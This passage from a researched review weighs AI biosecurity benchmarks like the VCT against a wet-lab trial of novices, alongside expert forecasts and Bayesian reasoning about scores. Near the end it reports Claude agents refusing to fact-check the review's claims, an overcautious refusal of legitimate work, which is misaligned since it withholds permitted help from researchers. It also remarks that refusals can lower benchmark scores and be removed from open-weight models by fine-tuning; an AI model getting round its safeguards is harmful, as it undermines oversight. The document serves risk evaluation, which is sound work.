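Part of the gap comes from the kind of help people needed. VCT questions cover problems that a competent researcher gets stuck on, while many participants in the trial struggled with earlier steps, such as choosing materials from a long inventory. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. The VCT would not have predicted that failure because it leaves out general molecular biology.

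Manual skill also matters. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because they needed to watch someone's hands. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to think that the models had helped them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Neither how much people used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells.

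AI does not always help, even with written tasks. In the long design task in the table, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that described the method, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. They suggest that this was because participants had to read the right literature but no longer had to search for it. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, which matters less to someone who already has it.

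Neither study covers the people who might gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They are also closer to the person described in a VCT question. A null result for novices is therefore only limited reassurance about how much AI could help a graduate student with a failed experiment.

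### What forecasters expected from the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

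Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. They greatly overestimated what beginners could do in eight weeks. But their two medians imply that AI would raise completion by only about a third, while the superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% imply a doubling. The virologists may have had a better sense of how little AI would add than of how hard their own work is for a beginner. (With 17 virologists, this could easily be chance.)

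One panel of forecasters had expected AI to take until the 2030s to match a team of virologists on the VCT, but it had done so by April 2025. A different panel then overestimated what would follow from such scores, expecting AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

The forecasts of catastrophe show a similar mismatch. In the institute's earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median rose from 0.3% to only 0.7%, even though a fivefold gain in completing lab tasks is far more direct evidence of danger than a test score. The two surveys defined the disaster slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that the earlier panel gave the VCT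 too much weight.

After the panel learned the actual results, its median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel expected 7% of an AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Those forecasts are cautious, given how much models have improved on the VCT since the summer of 2025.

### Hands and equipment

Skeptics of AI-enabled biological weapons have long argued that written tests miss somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people learn only through repetition. The trial partly supports them. Ho and Berg reply that virologists do not seem to consider physical skill a much bigger obstacle than others, and that much tacit knowledge is not physical. For example, knowing what a cloudy flask probably means is tacit knowledge that a model can state in writing.

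The other common objection is that a chatbot does not make a virology laboratory less expensive or easier to assemble unnoticed. This is true, but many people already have access to a laboratory, and for them advice may be harder to get than equipment.

Ho and Berg warned in 2025 that laboratory trials could exaggerate the risk by providing facilities that an attacker would have to find, or understate it by being too short and recruiting people with too little motivation. Both warnings apply to the Active Site trial, which gave participants a fully equipped laboratory but only eight weeks.

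### Why a low score reassures more than a high score alarms

Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on a biology benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". Someone trying to grow a virus is unlikely to get much help from a model that cannot answer virologists' questions. A model that can answer them might help, but the person may still fail for any of the reasons above.

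Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Let 95% of truly dangerous models beat the expert average, along with 60% of harmless ones, and let the chance that a new model is dangerous be 20% before anyone tests it. By Bayes' rule, a score above the average raises that chance to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.60} \approx 28\%,$$

while a score below the average lowers it to

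$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.40} \approx 3\%.$$

A high score has become even less informative as models have improved. If 95% of harmless models also beat the experts, a high score leaves the chance that a model is harmful at exactly 20%. The leading developers are roughly in this position today, as their models all score far above their thresholds. Raising the threshold would not help much unless someone knew which score corresponds to real success in a laboratory.

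A low score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. A model that refuses half of them may score below the experts even if it could have answered many of them correctly, and someone might later find a way around the refusals. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the right skills can try to remove the refusals through further training.

Ho and Berg thought caution was reasonable despite this ambiguity. In mid-2025 they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they thought it plausible and largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial has since made that possibility look less likely for the models of 2025, but it cannot settle the question for models that score 17 points higher on the VCT.

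Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, also reviews benchmarks, trials with people, safeguards and policy proposals in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). Its main question is how far evaluation results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's work as moving in the same direction in 2025, from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities.

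Turner also found that what a model knows differs from what it will do for a user. When Turner asked a group of Claude agents to check the review's facts, nearly every model Turner tried refused because of the subject matter, and Turner eventually checked them by hand. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of mid-2025. Safeguards may have become stricter since then, or Turner's material may have looked more dangerous than a set of test questions. A VCT score from a version of the model without safeguards would be the same in either case.
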